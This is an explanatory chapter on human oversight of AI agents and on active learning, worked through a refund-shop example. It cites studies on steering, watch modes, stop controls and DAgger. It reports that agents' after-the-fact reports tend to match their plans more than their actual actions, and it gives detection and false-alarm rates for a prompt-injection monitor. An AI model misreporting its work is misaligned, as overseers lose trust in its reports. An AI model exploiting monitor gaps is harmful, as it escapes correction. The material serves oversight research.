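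A ten-second delay on each of the shop's 903 daily actions would take two and a half hours a day, and the clerk would soon learn to ignore it. Delaying only the three large card refunds would take half a minute a day.

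## Watching and redirecting a system while it works

In active steering, the clerk has to notice mistakes and step in while the agent keeps working, but she doesn't have to answer repeated prompts.

### From the plan to handing back

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system that Microsoft built to study this way of working. A coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, write code and handle files. The user's screen shows text updates on one side and the live browser on the other.

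If the request is unclear, the coordinating agent asks about it first. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan or send it back, and nothing runs until she accepts it. For example, a refund clerk who knows that one carrier updates its tracking page a day late could add a second check before any payment.

While the agents work, each step appears under its own heading, and a progress bar shows how many steps are complete. The user can pause the agents and type a correction, or click in the browser to take control immediately. To return control, she sends a message. The interface reminds her to mention anything she changed, because an agent that hasn't been told about a change may undo it. If the rest of the plan no longer works, the coordinating agent writes a new one for her to approve.

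OpenAI says that when Operator hands control to the user to enter a password or payment details, it doesn't collect or take screenshots of what the user enters. This protects the information but leaves the agent with no record of what the user did, so it should read the page again before it continues.

The difficult part of redirecting a system is noticing that something has gone wrong. A departure from the plan is a poor warning sign because agents often depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that agents dropped an average of 28% of their planned steps in the coding sessions it examined, and that how far they strayed didn't predict whether developers later changed or removed their code. The person supervising therefore has to judge whether a skipped step mattered.

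The agent's own account won't help the clerk much. Across 5,115 sessions, the agents' reports covered about 9% of their actions. When an agent had strayed far from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had actually done. Agents wrote these reports after finishing, but a running commentary could have the same fault, so the clerk should follow the browser or the harness's log.

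In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a browser agent had to divide their attention between its written plan and its live actions. They focused on working out what the agent was doing, which made them more likely to miss manipulative designs on the page.

### What the Magentic-UI tests measured

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, with a language model playing the user. Working alone, the agents completed 30.3% of the tasks. When the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each task, they completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When a stronger model played the user, they completed 42.6%.

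Some of the larger gain came from the simulated user answering the question itself when the agents produced no answer, which happened in 18% of tasks. The simulated users commented on plans and replied to requests for help but never watched the agents work, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can spot a mistake halfway through. Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time.

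Real users often didn't step in when it mattered. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a study in which 12 people each ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two of the 12 noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

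All 12 participants were new to the software, and regular users might do better. But one said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and many wanted to leave the agents running in the background.

### Making sure that someone is watching

On sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email, Operator's watch mode pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The user can resume the work when she returns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a stricter version for Operator's successor. Once that agent enters a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stays on for the rest of the run.

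This is safer than ordinary steering, in which the agent keeps working unsupervised if the clerk leaves. It is unclear how much safer, because OpenAI's system card for Operator estimates the benefit of confirmations but not of watch mode.

A person at the screen may also not be paying attention, and software can't easily detect this. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart measurements in their coding study. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A watch mode that relied on the keyboard and mouse might therefore pause the agent while someone is reading carefully, but let it run while an inattentive person moves the mouse. Gaze and heart measurements didn't reliably separate the two groups either.

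Software can do some of the watching. OpenAI's Operator has a monitor that pauses the agent when it detects a possible prompt injection, which is on-screen text meant to hijack the agent. On a test set of 77 such attacks, the monitor missed one borderline case. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. An agent that views a new screen every two seconds would trigger a false alarm about every ten minutes at that rate. The monitor may do worse on unfamiliar attacks, since its catch rate was only 79% before OpenAI updated it in response to new ones.

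### How much the agent does before it stops

When an agent starts making mistakes, a short calculation shows how far it gets:

> further actions = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

Suppose the refund agent is working through a backlog and credits a customer every 2 seconds. The clerk notices a wrong credit after 10 seconds, takes 5 seconds to decide that it is wrong, and needs 1 second to stop the agent. In those 16 seconds, the agent issues 8 more credits. If those are all wrong too and each of the 9 mistakes costs $80, the total loss is $720.

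The calculation also shows which improvements are worth making:

| Situation | Seconds until the agent stops | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 8 |
| The stop button works instantly | 15 | 7.5 |
| The clerk notices in 5 seconds | 11 | 5.5 |
| She looks at the screen only once a minute | 46 on average | 23 |
| The agent acts every 10 seconds | 16 | 1.6 |
| Ten agents make the same mistake at once | 16 | 80 |

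A faster stop button hardly helps, because pressing it was already the quickest part. Slowing the agent helps a lot, but 300 credits would then take 50 minutes instead of 10, which takes more of the clerk's time if she watches throughout. The shop could run the first twenty credits slowly and then let the agent speed up.

The formula counts only what happens after the first mistake. To prevent the first mistake too, the clerk needs at least 16 seconds' warning. If the agent misreads the tracking page 4 seconds before it pays, she will be too late. Steering can therefore limit a run of small mistakes, but a single $1,500 refund still needs an approval gate.

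### Where an agent can safely stop

Suppose the clerk stops the agent after it has emailed a customer to confirm a refund but before it issues the credit. The customer now expects money that hasn't been sent, and the next person to open the order may not realise that the credit is missing. A safe stopping point is a moment when no job is half finished and the harness has saved a record of what is complete. For the refund agent, that moment comes between claims.

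If each claim involves three actions at 2-second intervals, the next safe point is about 3 seconds away on average, so the agent takes one or two more actions while the clerk waits. Waiting is usually better than leaving a claim half finished. But if the agent is deleting customer records, the clerk should stop it immediately and fix any half-finished claim later.

She therefore needs two controls, one that pauses the agent after the current claim and one that stops it at once. The immediate stop should also cancel queued actions and block the agent's credentials. Otherwise, work the agent has already passed to other programs may continue. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

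Resuming a session can be difficult too. Magentic-UI regularly saves the agents' internal state so that a session can continue later. Several participants wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and rerun the work from there. Rerunning a web search is fine, but rerunning a refund could send a second email.

Chen and colleagues recommend interrupt, pause and takeover controls so that human correction can keep up with a changing environment. But conditions can still change while the agent is paused, so it should reread the order before it continues, just as the harness should after a delayed approval.

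### How many agents one person can supervise

Mozannar and colleagues see people's limited ability to oversee many agents as the main obstacle to running them in parallel. A rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich, called fan-out, estimates how many systems one person can handle:

> fan-out = time a system can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

If an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her attention, the clerk has time to attend to four other agents while the first one works. The fan-out is therefore 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or 5.

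The interaction time should include finding out what the agent has been doing. One Magentic-UI participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". If catching up adds 2 minutes to the clerk's 3, the fan-out falls to 3.4, so she can supervise only three agents.

The estimate also assumes that the agents need the clerk one at a time. With five agents, she is busy for the whole 15-minute cycle. If the carrier's website fails and all five need her at once, the last one waits 12 minutes. If that agent pauses, it only loses time, but if it keeps working and makes a mistake every 2 seconds, it would make 360 mistakes before she got to it.

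Waits build up even without a shared cause. If the working and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of nearly 4 minutes with five agents and about 1.4 minutes with three. Agents running the same model with the same instructions are also likely to fail together, so the shop should treat the fan-out as an upper limit.

A supervisor also can't easily know how long to leave an agent alone if it gives no sign when it goes wrong. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervising many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and calls for clear criteria for when an agent must pause and ask. Such criteria can reduce the number of screens the clerk has to watch, as long as agents wait when she doesn't answer.

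### What experienced users do

The largest public study of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's, published in February 2026. It covers Claude Code and the customers' agents whose tool calls gave the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions.

Experienced Claude Code users manually approved actions less often and interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

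The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why people interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
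| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
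| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

When an agent asks a question, nobody has to notice the problem first, which removes the longest delay in the earlier example. But the agent asks only when it recognises that it is uncertain, and Anthropic cautions that an agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It may also repeat questions unless the system learns from the answers.

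For customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are the hardest to check. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may set a disproportionate share of the complex tasks.

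If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the 8 further actions in the earlier example would include at least one irreversible action about 6% of the time. The risk could be much higher if a malfunctioning agent is deleting files or sending emails.

### Whether more interruptions mean better supervision

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent and are better at judging when to step in. It therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action. This advice is plausible because people with approval fatigue may catch very few problems at an approval gate.

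But the rise could also have more ordinary explanations. A new user who approves each action can object at the prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt to object, possibly after the action has happened. Anthropic acknowledges that the product's default settings push new users towards approvals and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which would allow more time to interrupt in each turn, so interruptions per turn could rise even if interruptions per minute did not.

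Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. If experienced users make 32% of their interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, they interrupt for that reason in about 3% of turns. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions those interruptions prevented, or how many users missed.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction. A manager who sees the clerk interrupting more often should therefore find out what she is stopping, and how soon, before concluding that she is supervising well.

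### Losing track while watching

People who only watch a system tend to become slower at understanding it and taking over from it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It happens partly because people lose practice, as Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation", and partly because they build a poorer picture of what is going on when they watch passively.

Endsley and Kiris tested the second effect in 1995, in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with software that then failed. People who had a poor grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The researchers thought this was most likely because people had switched from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

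This affects the delay calculation, because the 10 seconds to notice and 5 to decide are for an alert clerk who knows the work. If she needs 30 seconds to notice and 20 to decide after an uneventful hour, the agent takes about 25 further actions before she stops it, instead of 8.

Mitchell and colleagues see the same irony in supervising AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They did not measure this effect in people who supervise agents, but some users describe something similar. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" and another who watched YouTube while a coding agent worked.

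This makes Anthropic's findings about experienced users harder to interpret. Many of them probably learned to program before they had agents, and their sense of when to interrupt may depend on that practice. Someone who starts out by watching agents work might run 750 sessions without developing that sense.

The refund shop can keep the clerk in practice by giving her some claims to settle from start to finish. Ten a day at five minutes each would take 50 minutes. She would open the tracking pages herself, so if a carrier moved the signature field, she would probably notice before the agent started to miss it.

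## Active learning: choosing which cases to ask about

If an agent stops to ask questions, the clerk doesn't have to watch it all day, but how much it learns from her answers depends on which cases it asks about. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), the main hypothesis behind active learning is that an algorithm that chooses its own training examples should perform better with fewer of them.

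### The question loop

Suppose the shop has 10,000 past claims and wants to train a model to predict whether a refund is right. Each training example needs a label, meaning the correct answer ("pay" or "refuse"), and only the clerk can supply it. The procedure is:

1. The clerk labels a few claims, perhaps 30, and the shop trains a model on them.
2. The model gives every unlabelled claim a score for how useful an answer would be.
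3. The clerk labels the claims with the highest scores.
4. The shop retrains the model on all the labels so far.
5. The shop repeats steps 2 to 4 until further answers add little.

To know when to stop labelling, the shop needs a test set of labelled claims drawn at random and kept out of training. The clerk can stop when accuracy on those claims has not risen for several rounds. Claims that the model chose would make a poor test set, because they are harder than ordinary ones. Labelling 300 test claims at two minutes each takes ten hours, and any estimate of the savings should account for that time.

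A live agent sees claims one by one, so it can't rank them all before asking about any. It can ask about each claim whose score passes a threshold. Some algorithms generate the cases they ask about, but Settles cites a handwriting experiment in which many of the generated images showed no recognisable character.

### How to score a case

Uncertainty sampling picks the case whose answer the model is least sure of. A common measure is entropy, which for two possible answers runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (a coin toss):

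> uncertainty = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

Another method, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels, or on different samples of them, and picks the case on which they disagree most. One way to measure this is the variance of their predictions:

> disagreement = average of (one model's p − the mean p)²

Expected improvement estimates how many future errors an answer would prevent. Nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the formula weights each possible answer by its probability:

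> improvement = errors expected now − Σ p(answer) × errors expected after that answer

Here are three claims with invented figures. The shop has three models and currently expects 40 errors in its next 1,000 claims.

| Claim | Each model's probability that a refund is right | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a different surname signed | 90%, 70%, 20% | 0.97 | 0.087 | 12 errors |
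| The customer and the driver contradict each other, with no other evidence | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1 error |
| The headphones, where all three models overlook the signature | 98%, 97%, 99% | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 0.4 errors |

For the surname claim, the mean probability is 60%, so the disagreement is (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.4²) ÷ 3, or 0.087. Suppose expected errors would fall from 40 to 30 if the clerk said "pay" and to 25 if she said "refuse". The weighted average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 = 28, a reduction of 12.

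Uncertainty sampling would select the case with the contradictory accounts, although the answer would teach the models almost nothing about other claims. The other two methods would select the surname case, where an answer could resolve a disagreement between the models and apply to many later parcels. None of the three methods would select the headphones case.

Expected improvement comes closest to what the shop wants, but it is very slow. The shop would have to retrain its model 20,000 times to choose one question from 10,000 claims with two possible answers each. Settles describes a faster compromise, which multiplies a case's uncertainty by its average similarity to the other cases, so that unusual cases score lower.

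With more than two possible answers, different versions of uncertainty sampling can choose different cases. Suppose the model gives "pay", "replace" and "refuse" probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for one claim, and 45%, 28% and 27% for another. Margin sampling chooses the first claim because the gap between its top two answers is smaller (5 points against 17). Entropy sampling chooses the second because all three answers are still plausible, which gives it the higher entropy (1.54 bits against 1.23).

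### Finding a cut-off by halving

Suppose a carrier rates its confidence in each delivery from 0 to 1, and the clerk refuses a refund whenever the rating is above some cut-off. The model has to find that cut-off to within 0.001.

It starts with a claim rated 0.5. If the clerk refuses it, the cut-off must be lower, so the next question is about a claim rated 0.25. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so after *n* answers the range is 1/2^*n* wide. Ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024, or slightly less than 0.001.

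Choosing claims at random is much less efficient. Once the clerk has refused a claim rated 0.6, her answer for one rated 0.9 adds no information about the cut-off. Only the nearest labels on either side of the cut-off matter, and with *n* random labels the gap between them averages about 2/*n*. Reaching a precision of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 labels. At two minutes each, 1,000 labels take about 33 hours of the clerk's time, compared with 20 minutes for ten well-chosen questions.

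Savings on real tasks are usually far smaller. In Settles's example of sorting online posts into baseball and hockey, a model trained on 30 labeled posts chosen by active learning was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% for one trained on 30 labeled posts picked at random.

### Why the savings shrink

Halving works only if every answer is right, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. If the clerk errs 10% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 92%, but takes 50 questions instead of ten.

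Active learning also selects borderline cases, where people are most likely to disagree. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that many methods assume each case has a single true label, which often isn't realistic. They distinguish annotators' mistakes from plausible differences of opinion. If two clerks disagree about a claim because the refund policy is vague, rewriting the policy will help more than asking a third clerk.

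Real decisions also depend on many things, such as the carrier, the price and the customer's history, so the boundary between "pay" and "refuse" is no longer a single point, and each answer rules out a smaller share of the possibilities. Settles reports that even for models that draw a straight boundary, active learning can in the worst case need a number of labels of the same order as random sampling. For example, if a fault affects only one carrier in one town, answers about other deliveries give no information about it.

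A different problem is that a poor starting model's scores are close to guesses. Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, tested ways of choosing which examples to label for ten text-sorting tasks. Starting with a varied, representative set of examples tended to beat a random start, but the advantage faded once the starting set exceeded about 300 examples. The advantage was large for a task with 77 categories of banking question and marginal for a task with two categories. No method of choosing later examples was best for every task.

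Labeling fewer claims does not always save time. If 100 chosen claims take five minutes each because they are hard, they take longer than 200 random ones at two minutes each. Settles found that methods that ignore such differences may do no better than random selection. The 20 highest-scoring claims may also all raise the same issue, such as different surnames, so a shop that sends claims in batches to interrupt its clerk less often should pick a varied batch.

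The cases chosen for labeling also suit the model that chose them, and may be less useful if the shop later switches to another model. Settles concluded that active learning reduces the number of labels needed in most published cases, but warned that researchers may be less likely to publish failures. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language-processing researchers, found that uncertain savings, complicated setup and inadequate tools still held the method back. A similar survey had identified the same obstacles more than 15 years earlier.

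### Learning from pairs of video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used active learning to teach an agent behaviour that is easier to recognise than to define. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers used these choices to train three predictors of human preference, then trained the agent to behave in ways the predictors rated highly.

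To choose its questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictors disagreed most. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour.

These savings came mainly from the predictors, which extended people's answers to the more than 99% of the agent's behaviour that nobody judged. Choosing which questions to ask mattered less. In tests with automated answers, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random.

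But the timing of the questions mattered. When the system asked all its questions at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies. The predictors had been trained only on early clips, which did not include the agent's later behaviour. A refund model could fail in the same way if the agent's behaviour or the refund claims changed after the shop stopped asking questions.

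### Recent results with language models

Developers now train language models using comparisons, in which a person, or another model used in place of a person, chooses the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers can use these choices to train the language model directly or to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer.

The largest reported savings come from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the system asked for a comparison of the pair on which 100 small predictors disagreed most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, it would ask about "positive" against "Neutral" but not about "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained by an older method on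 200,000.

Part of that tenfold saving comes from updating the model as answers arrive, rather than from asking better questions. The older method collects every comparison from the starting model before any training. A version of the new method that updated continuously but asked about random pairs also did much better than the older one. The answers came from a larger model trained on human preferences, so the experiment didn't test the method with real people. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons.

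*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs from the answers of 30 models, using an AI judge to label the pairs. The table shows how much training on each full set of pairs raised a model's average score on four benchmarks, and how much it raised a reward model's score on a separate benchmark.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model, points gained | Reward model, points gained |
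|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both probably good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good answer and one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no labelling | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Among the methods that used labels, choosing pairs with a large expected difference in quality worked best. The language model did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than on 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that models learn more from a clear contrast than from two strong answers of similar quality. However, always preferring the large model's answer needed no labels and worked slightly better still for the language model, so selection methods should be compared with this rule as well as with random selection. The rule did badly for reward models. Selecting pairs by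 expected difference reduced labelling but not computing, since all 30 models had to answer every prompt.

In contrast, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing cases. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or better at following instructions, again with AI judges. Their method chose the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in predicted quality. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help one model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training on random pairs but held steady on chosen ones.

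These results may conflict for several reasons. Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern model's own answers are already so informative that random pairs work well. The answers in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from 30 models and were more varied, so choosing which pairs to ask about may have helped more. But Asghari and colleagues drew all their answers from one model and still report a gain, perhaps because they trained predictors specifically to estimate uncertainty. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also found that adaptive choices beat random ones when human feedback was scarce.

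*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes an experiment at Google Ads that used labels from real experts. A language model first sorted adverts into harmful and harmless. The system then found pairs of very similar adverts that the model had labelled differently, and experts labelled those. The researchers compared models trained on roughly 250 to 450 expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers.

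On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, but it still needed far fewer labels to match the crowd's results. Training stopped when the models' scores levelled off, well below the experts' agreement with one another of about 0.8.

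The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the adverts. The expert labels were also more accurate, and about 40% of them were for harmful adverts, compared with about 5% of the crowd's. A fairer baseline would be the same number of expert labels on random adverts. The refund shop could run that comparison by having the clerk label 100 chosen claims and 100 random ones. It would then train a model on each set and test both models on a separate set of random claims. At two minutes a claim, the 200 training labels would take less than seven hours.

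### Errors the system is sure of

None of the scoring methods picked the headphones claim, because all three models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. Adding models to the committee wouldn't necessarily help, since models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. An agent that uses these scores to hand cases to people, but doesn't learn from their answers, can also miss confident errors like this one.

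*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The model can learn to tell them apart by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. If it requests labels only for animals of an ambiguous colour, it may never request one for a white dog. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) showed that language models also sometimes invent facts with high certainty, even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, and that existing remedies did little to prevent this.

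Such errors can be especially harmful because people take few precautions against predictions that look safe, as *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) points out. In the refund shop, the system holds doubtful claims for the clerk but immediately pays any claim it has confidently approved by mistake.

The simplest remedy is to add random checks of cases the agent didn't ask about. Suppose the agent asks about 20 of its 400 daily claims and is sure of the other 380, of which 1% are wrong. If the clerk checks ten of those 380 at random each day, at two minutes each, she spends 20 minutes a day. Even if she recognises every error she sees, she will need about 100 checks on average, or ten days, to find the first one. By then the agent will have made about 38 such mistakes, costing roughly $3,000 at $80 each. Checking 20 a day would halve the delay and the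 loss but take another 20 minutes a day.

Most of these checks only confirm that the agent was right. If the clerk has no extra time, the checks replace questions that would have taught the agent more, so it improves more slowly on the cases that are difficult for it. The best split between checks and questions depends on how far the shop can trust the agent's confidence. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, studied the related problem of estimating a statistic from a limited number of labels. They found that choosing cases to label by uncertainty can give a less accurate estimate than choosing them at random if the uncertainty scores are bad. Their method combines the two and relies more on random sampling when the scores are poor. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tested auditing methods that limit the error rate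 in AI-generated labels even when confidence scores are inaccurate.

The clerk can find more errors per check if the errors are concentrated in similar cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method that groups confident cases by similarity, samples from every group, and then returns more often to groups where it has found errors. Suppose one carrier handles a tenth of the confident claims and accounts for all the mistakes. After finding the first mistake, the clerk needs about ten checks of that carrier's claims to find another, instead of about 100 checks of confident claims chosen at random. But if the shop's data don't record what the bad claims have in common, the method does no better than random checks. The clerk's corrections while watching the agent can also reveal confident errors, if she notices them.

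### Labelling before release or during use

Labelling past claims before release exposes no customer to the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts "pay" for an old claim, no money is paid out, and the clerk's answer becomes a training example. Labelling during use is riskier because, although the agent can hold the claims it asks about, it acts on all the others with whatever it has learned so far.

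The early days are the most expensive. In the earlier worked example, the agent lost $25,000 over 30 days, more than $14,000 of it in the first ten. If the clerk had answered the 300 questions from those ten days before release, using past claims, the agent would have lost $1,000 a day at first instead of $2,000, and about $12,600 in its first 30 days of use. Her ten hours of answers would have cost the same. This assumes that old claims are as informative as new ones, which is less likely if the shop has changed its policy or its carriers.

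Some questions therefore have to wait until the agent is in use, and answering them doesn't undo what it has already done. The clerk's mistakes also matter more in active learning, because an agent that learns from a wrong answer may repeat the error on every similar claim, while a wrong answer at an approval gate affects one refund. The shop can reduce this risk by having a second person confirm any answer that will apply to many claims.

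## Learning from corrections while the system acts

The clerk's answer to a question about one parcel doesn't affect which claim arrives next, but within a claim, each of the agent's steps affects what it sees later. If it opens the wrong order, everything it reads from then on concerns the wrong customer. A person who corrects the agent while it works can therefore teach it how to recover from its own mistakes, which it can't learn from labelled claims.

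### Why copying recordings fails

Suppose the shop records the clerk handling 1,000 claims and trains an agent to do what she did on each screen. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. The clerk never opened a wrong order, so the recordings don't show how to get back from one. If the agent opens one, it will probably make another mistake that takes it even further from anything in the recordings.

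*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly such errors can accumulate. If a learner errs in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. A learner that recovered after each mistake would make only about Tε.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and always recovers, it averages 0.1 mistakes in 10 steps and 0.2 in 20. If it instead gets every step wrong after its first mistake, it averages about 0.5 in 10 steps and 2.0 in 20, so doubling the length of the job roughly quadruples the mistakes.

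More recordings of the same kind don't solve this. In one test, a program learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert (planning software) that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The program often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and extra recordings didn't improve its score.

### One round of DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner itself reaches. After some initial training on recordings, one round in the refund shop would go like this:

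1. The current agent works through some claims, and the harness saves every screen it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
2. The clerk records what she would have done on each screen. For the wrong order, she might write "go back and search by order number".
3. The shop adds her answers to all the earlier data.
4. The shop trains a new agent on the combined data and uses it in the next round.

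After the last round, the shop keeps whichever version does best on a separate set of claims. In the early rounds the expert can also take some of the steps, so that a poor learner doesn't spend the whole round stuck in one place.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. The track floats in space, so a driver who steers badly falls off. When the learner only copied the expert's laps, seeing more of them didn't reduce the number of falls. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 steering labels at five a second, so 15 rounds took around 50 minutes of driving.

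DAgger can make mistakes grow in proportion to T instead of T², but only if the expert could recover from the learner's errors. If one wrong action does damage that even an expert can't repair, the advantage may disappear. DAgger also lets a half-trained agent act while it gathers labels, so the shop should run these rounds on a test copy of its systems that can't pay anyone.

### Who decides when the person steps in

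Labelling every step is tedious, and people do it badly in real time. A driver whose steering wheel doesn't control the car gets no feedback, so her steering becomes a poor example for the system to learn from. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018; HG stands for "human-gated"), the person instead watches the learner, takes over when she thinks it is in danger, and keeps full control until she hands it back. The system learns only from what she does while in control.

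Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method they compared started from 10,000 recorded driving actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. The system trained to copy a human driver had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too small to show more than promise. The last HG-DAgger round needed fewer labels than planned because by then the car avoided most trouble by itself.

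HG-DAgger saves labelling but not watching, and it is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot request help. It does so in either of two situations:

- **The situation is novel.** Several models trained on the person's actions disagree about what to do, as in query by committee.
- **The situation is risky.** A separate model estimates a low chance of finishing the task from here. This catches steps that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

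The user sets a target rate for help requests, such as 1% of steps, and the system sets each threshold at a level that only 1% of past situations exceeded. Because there are two thresholds, the robot in the main test requested help at almost 2% of steps. The robot takes back control only when its own choice is close to the person's and the estimated risk is well below the level that triggers a request. This makes each human takeover longer but avoids repeated switching.

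In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table also includes two older methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per attempt in training | Human actions per attempt in training | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | Nobody | None | None | 24% |
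| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% |

Removing either the novelty rule or the risk rule lowered ThriftyDAgger's success rate to 49%, so both were useful. When people could still help after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20 attempts.
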